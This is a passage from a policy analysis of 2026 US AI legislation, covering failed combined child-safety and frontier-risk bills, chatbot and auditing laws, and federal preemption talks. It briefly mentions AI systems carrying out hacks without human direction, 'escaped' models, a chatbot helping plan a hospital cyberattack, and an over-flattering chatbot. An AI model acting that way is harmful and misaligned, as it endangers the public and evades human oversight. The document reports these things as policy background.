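The Senate did not pass either version. A Senate committee amendment contained the same child-only text, but on April 15 the Senate sent SB 2171 back to the Commerce and Labor Committee. The House bill reached the Senate on April 20 and got no further than a formal first reading. BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) lists the Senate bill as dead on April 24.

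HB 1898 was not enacted, so neither its child-safety provisions nor its catastrophic-risk provisions became law. The bill appears in the State of Tennessee's *Tracked and Passed Legislation* (2026), a report dated April 27, but its entry records only that the House passed it and does not give a chapter number, which Tennessee assigns to bills that become law.

A separate chatbot bill in Tennessee also lost most of its content. SB 1700 began as a ban on offering minors companion chatbots capable of encouraging self-harm. The Senate replaced the ban with a study of possible AI regulation, and LegiPlex (2026) lists that version as passed in May.

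### Nebraska replaces the whole bill

Senator Tanya Storer gave the fullest argument for putting child safety and catastrophic risk in one bill. At a February hearing on LB 1083 (Nebraska Legislature's *Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee*, 2026), she described two teenagers' suicides, then automated cyberattacks and AI instructions for making weapons. "These are not separate problems," she told the committee. She said the models that might cause a catastrophe also powered children's chatbots, and that in many cases the companies that built them did not fully understand them.

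Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, the group that later defended Illinois's audits, said he had developed the bill with child-safety groups, the religious community and others. The coalition's members had different priorities. Of the seven people who testified for the bill after Storer, only Doris described hacking, biological weapons or models that their creators struggle to control. The others, including two members of Mothers Against Media Addiction, a pediatrician and an official from the attorney general's office, concentrated on children. The Nebraska Catholic Conference's representative said both halves of the bill were important but that his organization was there "primarily for the child protection component."

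The bill would have created less general oversight capacity than Utah's. Storer hoped to bring its cost close to zero by sending incident reports to the attorney general's existing consumer protection staff. But staff who normally handle consumer complaints could then have had to interpret a report about an escaped model.

Nobody spoke against LB 1083 at its hearing. Tech Nebraska, an arm of the state chamber of commerce, objected in an online comment that the bill's rules were "overly broad" and might conflict with federal policy, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Legislative committee hears proposals to regulate AI chatbots* (2026). CCIA, a national trade association, opposed the bill in March in *LB 1083* (2026). On the afternoon of the hearing, Tech Nebraska, the Omaha chamber and Google had all testified for LB 1185, a narrower chatbot bill whose sponsor had worked with industry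 on the wording. Tech Nebraska's director praised LB 1185 partly because it would not make model developers automatically liable for how others used their models.

On March 24 the committee sent LB 1083 to the full legislature with an amendment that replaced its entire text. According to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026), the new text came from another senator's bill, which would have barred minors from human-like chatbots and let users sue. The amendment replaced frontier duties with child-safety duties, which is about as close to direct evidence of crowding out as legislative records usually come.

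But the statement gives no reason for the change, which may have been procedural. Each senator can name one priority bill a year, which improves that bill's chance of a debate. Storer had named LB 1083, and the committee may have wanted to give the other chatbot bill that chance. The amendment also deleted LB 1083's own child-safety duties, not only its catastrophic-risk ones. The Catholic Conference and the Nebraska Family Alliance, which had testified for LB 1083, had supported the replacement text too, so they had little reason to fight for the original.

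Legislators never debated the replacement. They instead put LB 1185 into LB 525, a bill on the privacy of farm data, and passed it 49–0, according to Unicameral Update's *2026 Session Review* (2026). The governor approved it on April 14, and LB 1083 died three days later. Nebraska had considered three approaches to chatbots, and it enacted the one Google supported.

### Illinois and Connecticut

Illinois, by contrast, kept catastrophic risk and dropped child safety. It enacted SB 315, which does not require a child safety plan, instead of Representative Daniel Didech's combined bill. Legislators could leave children out of SB 315 partly because other bills in the same Senate package covered them.

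Unlike bills that pair child safety with catastrophic risk, Connecticut's SB 5 regulates AI broadly and includes some provisions on frontier developers. It shows that such provisions can pass in a bill that is mostly about other things. A broad bill gives negotiators more to trade than a two-subject bill, and a few frontier clauses attract less attention in it. SB 5 is weaker evidence about the child-safety coalition, because its supporters had many other reasons to vote for it.

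| Bill | Frontier duties | Child-safety duties | Supporters | Opponents | Outcome and what survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 286 | Safety plan, risk summaries, incident reports | Separate plan, summaries and reports, for frontier developers with large chatbots | Bereaved parents, Utah PTA | White House; legislative leaders declined to advance it | No floor vote; a deepfake law passed, but a chatbot bill failed |
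| Tennessee HB 1898 / SB 2171 | Safety plan, risk summaries, incident reports | The same, for large chatbot companies | Mostly Republican sponsors | NetChoice | House passed only the child-safety half; Senate passed neither |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Safety plan, risk summaries, incident reports | The same, for large chatbot companies | Secure AI Project, parents' and religious groups, attorney general's office | Tech Nebraska, CCIA | Committee replaced the text, which then failed; a narrower chatbot law passed |
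| Illinois, Didech's bill | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | For SB 315: Secure AI Project, Anthropic, OpenAI | To SB 315's audits: TechNet | SB 315 passed with frontier duties only |

### Why the bills failed

White House pressure best explains why Utah dropped HB 286. A committee had approved the bill unanimously before the administration intervened, and the leaders who then dropped it repeated the administration's concerns. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* reports that the White House also contacted Florida legislators about Governor Ron DeSantis's AI proposals. It argues that the pressure was not really about sparing companies a patchwork of state rules, because David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had praised New York's governor for moving her state's law closer to California's, and Fiefia had modeled HB 286 on that same California law.

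The evidence that the White House influenced Tennessee and Nebraska is mostly timing. In recommendations to Congress published on March 20 and quoted by Bos, the White House said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development." Nebraska's committee replaced LB 1083 four days later, and Tennessee's child-only amendment existed by April 10. Legislators who wanted to avoid a fight with Washington would have cut the frontier-model provisions and kept the child-safety ones, as Tennessee's House did. But legislators who cared little about frontier models might have done the same, and neither state's records include a reason for the choice.

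Party control fits the broad pattern even better. California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut all have Democratic governors and legislatures, while Republicans run Utah and Tennessee and dominate Nebraska's officially nonpartisan legislature. But Republican legislators sponsored all three failed bills and approved two of them unanimously in committee with the frontier duties intact, so the pattern doesn't show that they disliked those duties. They may have had more to lose than Democrats did by defying a Republican president, in which case party control and White House pressure are largely the same explanation. A similar memo to Illinois's Democratic leaders might even have helped SB 315.

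Lack of time is a weaker explanation, at least for Utah. Its session lasts only 45 days, but legislators passed 541 of the 1,015 bills filed, according to *2026 Utah Legislature ends with feelings of one long ‘Groundhog Day’* (McKellar, Cabrera and colleagues, 2026). HB 286 was ready for a floor vote with a month to go, and HB 438 went through committees in both chambers and reached a Senate vote in less than a month. Time could have mattered more in Tennessee, where the House passed its bill about a week before the Senate bill died, and in Nebraska, where the rewritten bill had just over three weeks. But legislators in those two states had already removed the frontier duties, which a shortage of time cannot explain.

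Industry lobbying could also explain why child-safety measures struggled. The Utah and Tennessee chatbot bills failed or shrank even though neither contained frontier duties, and Nebraska passed the version that business groups liked. But the industry was divided, with Anthropic and OpenAI supporting frontier duties in Illinois a few weeks after trade groups fought them elsewhere. Lobbying probably influenced which text survived, but only the White House is known to have told a legislator that no version would be acceptable.

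Three failures are also not very surprising. About 47% of the bills filed in Utah in 2026 did not pass. If every bill had that chance of failing, three chosen at random would all fail about one time in ten, and new regulation of powerful companies surely faces worse odds than a routine bill. The cases are also not independent, since the texts were so alike and all three faced the same federal policy. We therefore cannot infer from them how often combined bills fail, or whether a bill with only frontier duties would have done any better in Utah or Tennessee, where it might never have had a hearing.

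These bills are better evidence about how such a coalition holds together under pressure. Combining child safety with catastrophic risk won frontier duties a friendly hearing in three conservative states, where parents and churches spoke in support. Legislators later separated the two subjects anyway, and nearly all of Tennessee's House voted to do so. Yet dropping the frontier duties did not save the Tennessee or Nebraska bill, so those duties were not the only obstacle to the child protections.

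Utah may soon provide a clearer comparison. Schultz said the House would keep studying HB 286, and Cox hopes the chatbot bill will pass next session. If legislators take up both in 2027 and pass only the chatbot bill, it will be much harder to attribute HB 286's failure to a lack of time or a general reluctance to regulate AI.

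## Do laws about chatbots, deepfakes and discrimination give anyone power over dangerous models?

Nebraska finished its 2026 session with a chatbot law but no duties for frontier AI developers, and most states that regulate AI are in a similar position. The failure of the combined bills would matter less if laws on present harms already gave officials some control over the most capable models.

### How many laws, and about what

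New York University's Center on Technology Policy counts state AI laws every year. Its *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) gives totals of 159 for 2025 and 109 for the first half of 2026. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* gives a lower 2025 total of 144, but includes a separate figure for deepfakes.

| Subject | Laws in 2025 | Laws in 2026, to July 1 |
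|---|---|---|
| All AI laws (NYU count) | 159 | 109 |
| Deepfakes (MultiState count) | 67 | No matching figure |
| Companion chatbots | 2 | 14 |
| Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination | 0 | 0; Colorado cut back the one it had |
| Frontier models | 2 | 0; Illinois followed on July 6 |

Deepfake laws made up almost half of the 144 laws MultiState counted for 2025, and laws on frontier models a little over 1%. Only 28 of the 144 placed mandates on private companies, and most of those applied to one industry or use. In the NYU count, chatbot laws rose from about 1% of the total in 2025 to 13% in the first half of 2026.

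These shares are poor evidence of crowding out. Every state that wants to punish people for making sexual deepfakes needs its own law, whereas a single frontier law in California reaches most of the companies that train frontier models. If all 50 states passed the same deepfake law and one passed a frontier law, frontier laws would be 2% of the total and could still cover nearly the whole industry. The share also depends on which laws are counted. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI*, which looked only at bills affecting industry, found that 20 of 210 had passed in 2025. If both frontier laws are among the 20, their share is 10%.

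Chatbot laws multiplied between 2025 and 2026 while frontier laws did not. That change is harder to dismiss, but federal policy explains it at least as well. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 threatened state AI laws but exempted child safety, and Babwah Brennen thinks this may have steered legislators toward subjects the administration had said it would leave alone. The number of states passing any AI law by July also fell, from 39 in 2025 to 29 in 2026.

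Bills on discrimination did even worse than bills on frontier models, although discrimination is a present harm with a large coalition behind it. Babwah Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues found in *State Technology Policy Report 2025* that all of the dozens of comprehensive discrimination bills failed that year. They attribute this partly to the administration's opposition to diversity programs. So if work on chatbots took up legislators' time, it may have left them less time for other present harms as well as for catastrophic risk.

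The same researchers suggest that the push for a federal moratorium spurred some Democratic states to regulate, citing the RAISE Act as an example. But the push can explain only the act's later stages, because Alex Bores introduced it in March 2025, two months before the House passed the moratorium.

### What six laws require

The six laws below cover the main kinds of present harm. None mentions weapons of mass destruction or loss of control, so the table omits the question about severe harms that have not yet happened.

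| Law | Who it binds | Testing before release | Reports, and to whom | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 (2025) | Operators of companion chatbots | No | Yearly count of crisis referrals, to the Office of Suicide Prevention | Injured users, by suing |
| California SB 1119 (2026) | The same operators | Yes, for harms from children's use | Audit summaries, to the attorney general | Public prosecutors; injured children and their parents |
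| Nebraska LB 525 (2026) | Chatbot operators | No | None; operators refer users to crisis services | Attorney general |
| Colorado AI Act (2024, since replaced) | Developers and users of software for decisions such as hiring and lending | Yearly assessments of discrimination, by the companies using it | Discrimination they discover, to the attorney general | Attorney general |
| Texas TRAIGA (2025) | State agencies; private companies, mainly for intentional harms | No | None; the public can complain to the attorney general | Attorney general |
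| Federal TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | People who post intimate images without consent; platforms that host them | No | None; victims ask the platform to remove the image | Federal prosecutors; Federal Trade Commission |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the furthest of these laws from regulating frontier models, because it places no duties on the companies that train image models. It was the only major federal law squarely about AI by early 2026, according to Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026). It makes posting a sexual deepfake of a real person a crime and requires platforms to remove one within 48 hours of a valid request.

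Colorado's 2024 act imposed duties on AI developers. A developer that learned its product had probably caused discrimination would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Colorado passed this reporting duty more than a year before any state passed a frontier law. But legislators delayed the act and then, in 2026, replaced it with SB 189, which has lighter duties. Both versions cover decisions that affect individuals, such as who gets a job. Even the stricter 2024 act would not have required anyone to check whether a model could help make a pathogen.

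Texas's law is more interesting because its bans apply to developing AI as well as using it. TRAIGA, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, forbids companies to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent of encouraging suicide, violence or crime. It also gives the state power to investigate developers: after a complaint, the attorney general can demand a description of a system's training data, known limitations and safeguards. But because the ban requires intent, it would not cover a developer who carelessly released a model that helped with a cyberattack, and no frontier developer intends its model to do that. Legislators had considered a broader bill, but the final version removed many of its mandates on private companies, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025).

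Nebraska's law is typical of the chatbot laws of 2026. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compared 12 of them in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. All 12 require operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to refer those who mention suicide to a crisis service. Most add protections for minors, such as blocking sexual content. Five of the laws, including Idaho's and Nebraska's, cover any bot that simulates human conversation, so they apply to general-purpose chatbots as well as products sold as companions. They therefore cover more frontier developers, but only as operators of their own chatbots.

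Laws about catastrophic risk likewise do little about near-term harms. Critics of SB 53 complained that its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out disinformation, racism and sexism, and that the law does not cover governments that use AI to deny people services or accuse them of fraud (CalMatters, 2025). A civil-rights group that helped pass a law like SB 53 would get very little from it.

### Would SB 243 reveal a cyberattack?

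Suppose that in March 2027 a man plans an attack on a hospital's computer network using a chatbot, which gives him a list of weaknesses to look for and some of the code. Would the state find out through SB 243's reporting duty?

The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, according to the text from the California Legislature. Many attackers would use a coding tool, which is probably exempt. In this example, the attacker uses a general chatbot that other people treat as a friend, so the law applies.

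The attacker never mentions suicide, so the chatbot never refers him to a hotline and the operator's yearly count of crisis referrals does not include his conversation. If he did mention it, the count would go up by one, but the report still could not identify him or describe what else he had asked for.

If the operator discovered the plan itself and wanted to warn the state, it could not use this report, because the report "shall include only the information listed" in the statute. Each report also covers the previous calendar year, so a conversation in March 2027 would not appear until the 2028 report. That report would go to a suicide-prevention office in the public health department, which has no reason to employ anyone who understands hacking.

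An earlier version of SB 243 would have been slightly more useful. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, it required operators to count how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. That count would have measured a fault in the chatbot's behavior, whereas the final law measures how often a safeguard worked. It still would not have detected the hospital attack.

SB 53 would not require a report of this plan either, because it covers cyberattacks only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here a man is directing the model. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law also did not cover the real hack of July 2026, even though that hack had no human attacker. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this gap a mistake.

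SB 53 at least lets members of the public, as well as developers, report incidents to the state's emergency agency. According to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack, each report must include a short, plain description of what happened and whether it involved a model in internal use. A hospital employee or a worried engineer could report the attack, although neither would have to.

### When a chatbot duty affects the model's training

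A company can obey most chatbot laws without changing the model. It can update its app to include a notice that the user is talking to an AI, a link to a crisis line or a time limit, even if it rents the model from another company.

Connecticut's law is harder to satisfy with a filter. As Tobey and colleagues point out, it forbids companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Most other states require only reasonable measures to prevent harmful output. A filter blocks some output but leaves the underlying ability in place, and teenagers are good at getting around filters. If a court reads "capable of" strictly, a company might have to use a model trained differently or stop serving minors, which many companies would find cheaper.

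California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Besides time limits and parental controls, it requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering children excessively, encouraging them to rely on it emotionally or claiming to be conscious (full list in CalMatters, 2026). A word filter can catch claims of consciousness but will struggle with praise that is "disproportionate to the context." Flattery tends to come from training. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering, and traced the problem partly to how it had used user feedback in training. An operator could first try giving the model written instructions, and a court might accept those as reasonable, but a lasting solution may well require the developer to retrain the model.

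The direct benefit for catastrophic risk would be small. A model that flatters people less still knows just as much about viruses.

SB 1119's limits on chatbot memory may matter more. The bill restricts chatbots' use of memories from earlier conversations with children, because those memories can weaken an operator's safety measures. An operator can turn memory on by default for users aged 16 and 17 only if it has controls that prevent this weakening. People who want help with a weapon exploit a similar weakness when they wear down a model's refusals over a long exchange. A developer that learns how to keep its safeguards stable for teenagers could use the same technique to resist these attempts.

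The law also gives companies a reason to extend its protections to adults, because an operator that does not want to determine users' ages may instead apply most of the child protections to everyone. A child-safety law could plausibly make a frontier model somewhat harder to misuse in this way. But this depends on engineering choices that the law does not require, and nobody can observe the effect before the main duties begin in July 2027.

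### Auditors for children, and for everything else

SB 1119 is also the only chatbot law in the country that requires risk assessments and independent audits for child safety, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess how it could harm children, describe its tests and, if it used only public benchmarks, explain why. It must also take reasonable steps against the risks it finds.

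The harms an operator must assess include "reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm" caused by a child's use of the chatbot. The definition does not require the child to be the victim, so a prosecutor could argue that an operator should test whether its chatbot would help a 15-year-old plan a shooting. The duty to reduce risks covers only harm to children, but another section requires reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging a child to hurt others.

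Each operator must be audited by January 2029, or before it first offers a chatbot if that is later, and every two years after that. It must also be audited before releasing a major change that it has assessed as riskier for children. Operators with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt until 2032. The attorney general receives a summary of each audit and can obtain the full report for cause, though the company may redact trade secrets.

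The day before signing SB 1119, Governor Newsom signed two broader laws on auditing. SB 813 sets criteria for organizations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state from 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the second law covers any audit of the controls that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law, whatever harm that law addresses. An auditor may not evaluate its own work or have a financial interest in the company. Its team must have the expertise the audit requires, and the report must list anything the auditor could not check.

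California's frontier law, SB 53, does not require audits. But if a developer hired an auditor to check whether it was following its SB 53 framework, the auditor would have to register and obey the same rules as one checking a chatbot for child safety. If California later required audits under SB 53, as Illinois does under its own frontier law, it would already have a list of auditors and a way to remove bad ones. Firms that start with child-safety audits in California could also bid for frontier audits in Illinois, if they hired people who understand frontier risks.

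This is the best example so far of a general tool that a present-harm law could help build. SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, and which one applies depends on whether AB 1405 becomes law, so the drafters clearly planned the child-safety audits and the general registry together. AB 1405's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, also wrote the strict chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis from that year listed industry associations as opponents of AB 1405 and, as supporters, Oakland Privacy and Transparency Coalition, neither of which is mainly concerned with catastrophe.

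An amendment to AB 1405 suggests how the registry's purpose widened. The bill's official summary first described existing law on automated decision systems, such as software that screens applicants. A later version refers to the frontier law instead. Legislative lawyers write these summaries, so the change does not prove that Bauer-Kahan had new aims, but by then the frontier law was part of the bill's background.

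Concern about present harms was only one of the forces behind the auditing laws. When Newsom signed them, he referred to "the concerns raised in recent incidents," according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime before national and international standards were ready. The July hack and OpenAI's support may have mattered as much to the governor as the privacy groups did.

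California will not test auditors' skill before adding them to the registry, and it must state publicly that registration is not an endorsement. An audit of a company's compliance with a weak law may also provide little evidence of whether its model is dangerous.

### The agencies and their records

Reports and audits are useful only if someone reads them and can act on them. By late 2026, little public information was available about the agencies most likely to do this.

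| Body | Resources for AI | What it had done by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | A reporting portal run by its cybersecurity center; no published staff figure for it | Accepted reports since January 2026; no published count |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Fees from large frontier developers | No mandatory reports; the duty starts in January 2027 |
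| Illinois attorney general | Shares frontier reports with the state emergency agency | No mandatory reports; the duty starts in January 2027 |
| Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | A small office in the commerce department | Worked on mental-health chatbots; HB 286, which would have sent it frontier reports, failed |
| Federal Trade Commission | Roughly 1,200 staff in 2025 for all its work | Ordered seven companies to describe how they test companion chatbots |
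| CAISI | Technical staff inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology | Tested advanced models; it has no power to fine a developer |

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only California has a reporting duty already in force. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal for incident reports and for developers' summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but it does not show how many reports have been filed. The state does not have to publish its first annual, anonymized summary until 2027. No penalty under SB 53 had become public by late 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether developers have had nothing to report, have kept quiet or have filed reports that officials are still reading.

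The emergency agency is large, but very little of it deals with AI. The governor proposed about $3 billion and 1,914 positions for it in 2026–27, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Of that money, $2.4 billion is for grants and disaster funding, and the agenda's overview has no separate figure for frontier AI. The agency also has a mixed record with complex technology. Since 2019 it has spent $456.6 million on a digital 911 system, which it paused in late 2024 after reports of lost and misrouted calls. A different part of the agency runs that project, so its problems are only weak evidence about how the cybersecurity center would perform. But a few specialists in a large disaster agency may struggle to get their superiors' attention.

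California's attorney general may become a better example of general oversight capacity. The office already enforces SB 53, and SB 1119 requires it to open a complaint system for companion chatbots by January 2028. The statute does not limit complaints to child safety, so someone could use the system to report a chatbot that helped plan the hospital attack. Penalties the attorney general wins under SB 1119 go into a fund for public-rights enforcement, so a fine for harming children might eventually help pay for an investigation of a frontier developer. The state's Justice Department has 6,093 positions and a proposed budget of $1.3 billion, although most of its work does not involve technology.

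Colorado is a smaller example. In August 2026 its attorney general, who would also have enforced the state's 2024 discrimination act, proposed rules that may shape how the state enforces its chatbot law. Lawyers who had prepared to regulate hiring software could help regulate chatbots too. They would still be working on present harms, though, and Colorado has no law on frontier models.

### Capacity that came from somewhere else

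Governments have reused staff and systems for frontier AI, but mostly from older fields. California's reporting portal belongs to a cybersecurity center. New York put its frontier office in a financial regulator. Since 2017, that regulator has required banks and insurers to report cyberattacks within 72 hours, the same deadline the RAISE Act sets. Both states created these bodies to deal with hacking and financial risk, long before campaigns about chatbots began.

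In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission also used an old power to ask Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and four other chatbot companies how they measured and tested for harm to children before and after release. Section 6(b) of its founding statute lets the commission require companies to answer questions even if it does not suspect them of breaking a law. It could ask the same companies how they test whether their chatbots would help with cyberattacks. After the first inquiry, its staff would at least know whom to ask and what kind of records the companies keep.

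There is no public record of any of the six bodies in the table dealing with a catastrophic risk by using staff, a reporting system or a legal power created for chatbots, deepfakes or discrimination. This is weak evidence against spillover, because there has been little time for it to happen. Most of the chatbot laws take effect in 2027, and California's registry opens two years later.

The events of late 2026 suggest that an alarming incident can expand regulatory capacity faster than either kind of coalition. After the hacks, Newsom ordered California's agencies to develop new safety rules that revived parts of the frontier bill he had vetoed in 2024 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November the state announced its next steps toward mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety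 framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out its frontier law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. A well-staffed office could make up for some of the gaps in SB 53's text, whoever had campaigned for it.

By July 2026 the Trump administration had restricted or delayed the release of some of the most advanced models on national-security grounds, according to Babwah Brennen. None of the state laws authorizes such restrictions or delays. The administration acted while opposing state frontier laws, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act gave it no new power to restrict models.

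## Can the coalition be split by exempting child safety from federal preemption?

The Trump administration opposed state frontier laws but repeatedly promised to protect children. These positions are politically compatible because child-safety advocates are the coalition's most popular members and, as in the invented legislature, preemption might pass once they have what they want. Blackburn and Cruz tried this approach in their June 2025 compromise, but child-safety groups did not trust the wording. Over the following year, the White House tried twice more, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with Common Sense Media.

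### What the December 2025 order exempts

President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on December 11, 2025. An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot cancel a state law by itself. This one, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes a "minimally burdensome" national framework US policy and directs several agencies to act against state laws that conflict with it.

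The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge such laws. It can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal rules, or is otherwise unlawful. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and say which ones the task force should look at. States with laws on the list would lose some of their remaining federal broadband money.

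The order's exemption for child safety applies only to a legislative recommendation that two White House advisers were to write for Congress. The advisers could not propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety, data centers or how states buy and use AI. The sections on lawsuits and broadband money have no such exemption, so the order would let the task force sue over a child-safety law on chatbots.

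Frontier laws get no exemption anywhere, and two parts of the order seem aimed at laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which mostly require developers to publish and report information. Commerce's list must include any law that may unconstitutionally force AI developers to "disclose or report information." The Federal Communications Commission must also consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

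The order did little direct damage to frontier laws in its first months. The attorney general set up the task force on January 9 (Justice Department, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). In April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's discrimination act, the only state law the order mentions. The law firm Proskauer thought this was the government's first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law (*Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, 2026). SB 53 had been in force for almost four months by then. Axios could not confirm that the case was part of the task force's work (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

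The Colorado case would also be a poor model for challenging a frontier law. The Justice Department argued that Colorado violated the Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection guarantee by making companies prevent unintended differences in how their products affect people of different races and sexes. Frontier laws do not deal with race or sex, so a challenge to SB 53 would need a different argument, probably about free speech or interstate commerce.

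Commerce missed its March 11 deadline for publishing its list, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). This also delayed the reporting standard, because the communications commission's 90 days start only when the list is published. MultiState found that the threat to broadband money still persuaded Virginia legislators to hold back on AI bills. But Illinois enacted its frontier law in July, and California was still accepting reports under SB 53 in late 2026.

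The order required nothing of child-safety groups, so they could neither accept nor refuse this exemption, which makes it a weak test of their loyalty. State legislators had more reason to respond to it, and Tennessee's House voted to keep the child-safety half of a combined bill and drop the rest. But the administration needed Congress to override frontier laws outright. In March it published its legislative framework and asked Congress to enact it by the end of the year, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026).

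### The trade reported in June 2026

Senator Blackburn, who had broken the 2025 compromise, led the negotiations this time. According to Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026), her office said she was finalizing a package that combined preemption with three things she wanted: the Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), the NO FAKES Act, and age verification. KOSA would give online platforms a "duty of care," requiring them to take reasonable steps to reduce harm to children from features such as endless scrolling. The NO FAKES Act would let people sue over unauthorized digital copies of themselves.

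Blackburn had political reasons to want a deal. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* that Blackburn was running for governor of Tennessee and that Trump had not yet endorsed anyone in the race.

No confirmed time limit for Blackburn's package is public. Some accounts say that states would have lost their power to regulate AI for three years. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) gives that figure and credits the story to Axios. But Axios attached the three years to a different proposal, a House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, so the figure is probably a mix-up.

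It is less clear what states would have lost, because the people involved described the package differently. Blackburn's spokesperson told Politico that it would stop states only from legislating on "the same subject matter" (*White House's new push to block state AI laws*, 2026). On June 8, the White House presented a broader restriction to child-safety groups, according to people familiar with the meeting who spoke to Mitchell (*Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*, 2026).

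| Version | State child-safety laws | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation described in the December order | Kept, if otherwise lawful | Overridden if they conflict with federal policy |
| Blackburn's office, June | Overridden on subjects the package covers | Apparently kept, since the package did not cover frontier models |
| White House presentation, June | Overridden widely, including rules on social media and chatbots | Unresolved |

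The June offer therefore nearly reversed the December order's promise to leave state child-safety laws alone, because it would have replaced many of them with federal ones. If the White House had settled for preempting only those laws, a state could have lost its chatbot law and kept its frontier AI law.

### How child-safety groups answered

The White House invited RAINN, a nonpartisan group that works against sexual violence, and three conservative organizations: the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the American Principles Project and the Ethics and Public Policy Center. It also met with Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. The conservative groups were probably the coalition members most likely to accept a Republican administration's offer, so their hesitation is more significant than a liberal group's refusal would have been.

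Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project was the most open to a deal. He told Politico that the White House understood that "a robust kid safety package is how you get to preemption" and was looking for something that could win 60 Senate votes. But he and others asked for more, especially the GUARD Act, a bill to protect minors from chatbots. They also wanted strong federal rules on any subject where states lost their own.

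Others withheld their endorsement until they could read the text. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies told Mitchell that preemption must be "scoped" to the protections in the federal law. He said his side would oppose anything wider because it would "preempt far more than what you protect." An unnamed conservative advocate told Politico that it was "not normal" to trade child-safety bills for broader preemption, and worried that this could block state action that children might need in future. Another advocate was alarmed that Meta had reportedly dropped its opposition to KOSA, and suspected that a version Meta could accept would be too weak.

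None of the child-safety advocates quoted in these reports mentioned frontier models. They were protecting their own state laws and their ability to pass new ones. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that by June 24 such groups were "uncomfortable" with preempting state laws. But no group is known to have rejected every version of the trade. A White House official said that nobody had agreed to anything and that the administration had no position on the proposals.

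The package also had opponents who cared little about keeping state AI laws. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favors preemption, thought combining the issues could "sabotage" the debate on each (ITIF's *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI Deepfakes and Children's Safety* (2026)). The James Madison Institute, a conservative think tank in Florida, feared for free speech online and urged the administration to abandon the package.

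Congress then began moving child-safety bills without the trade. On June 29 the House passed a package called the KIDS Act by a wide margin, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Although the package was devoted entirely to children, it still divided people who wanted to protect them. It left out the duty of care, which Blackburn considered essential, and more than 40 state attorneys general opposed it because it would preempt state laws, according to TechYes' *More than 40 state AGs oppose a federal kids online safety package* (2026).

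The trade needed votes from Senator Cantwell's party, but she saw no reason to tie child safety to "bad AI policy" (Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026)). That summer, Blackburn's package was still waiting for the administration's approval (IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*). A Senate committee later approved four child-safety bills, some covering chatbots (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a different trade, preemption in exchange for federal power to block unsafe models.

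### OpenAI's agreement with Common Sense Media

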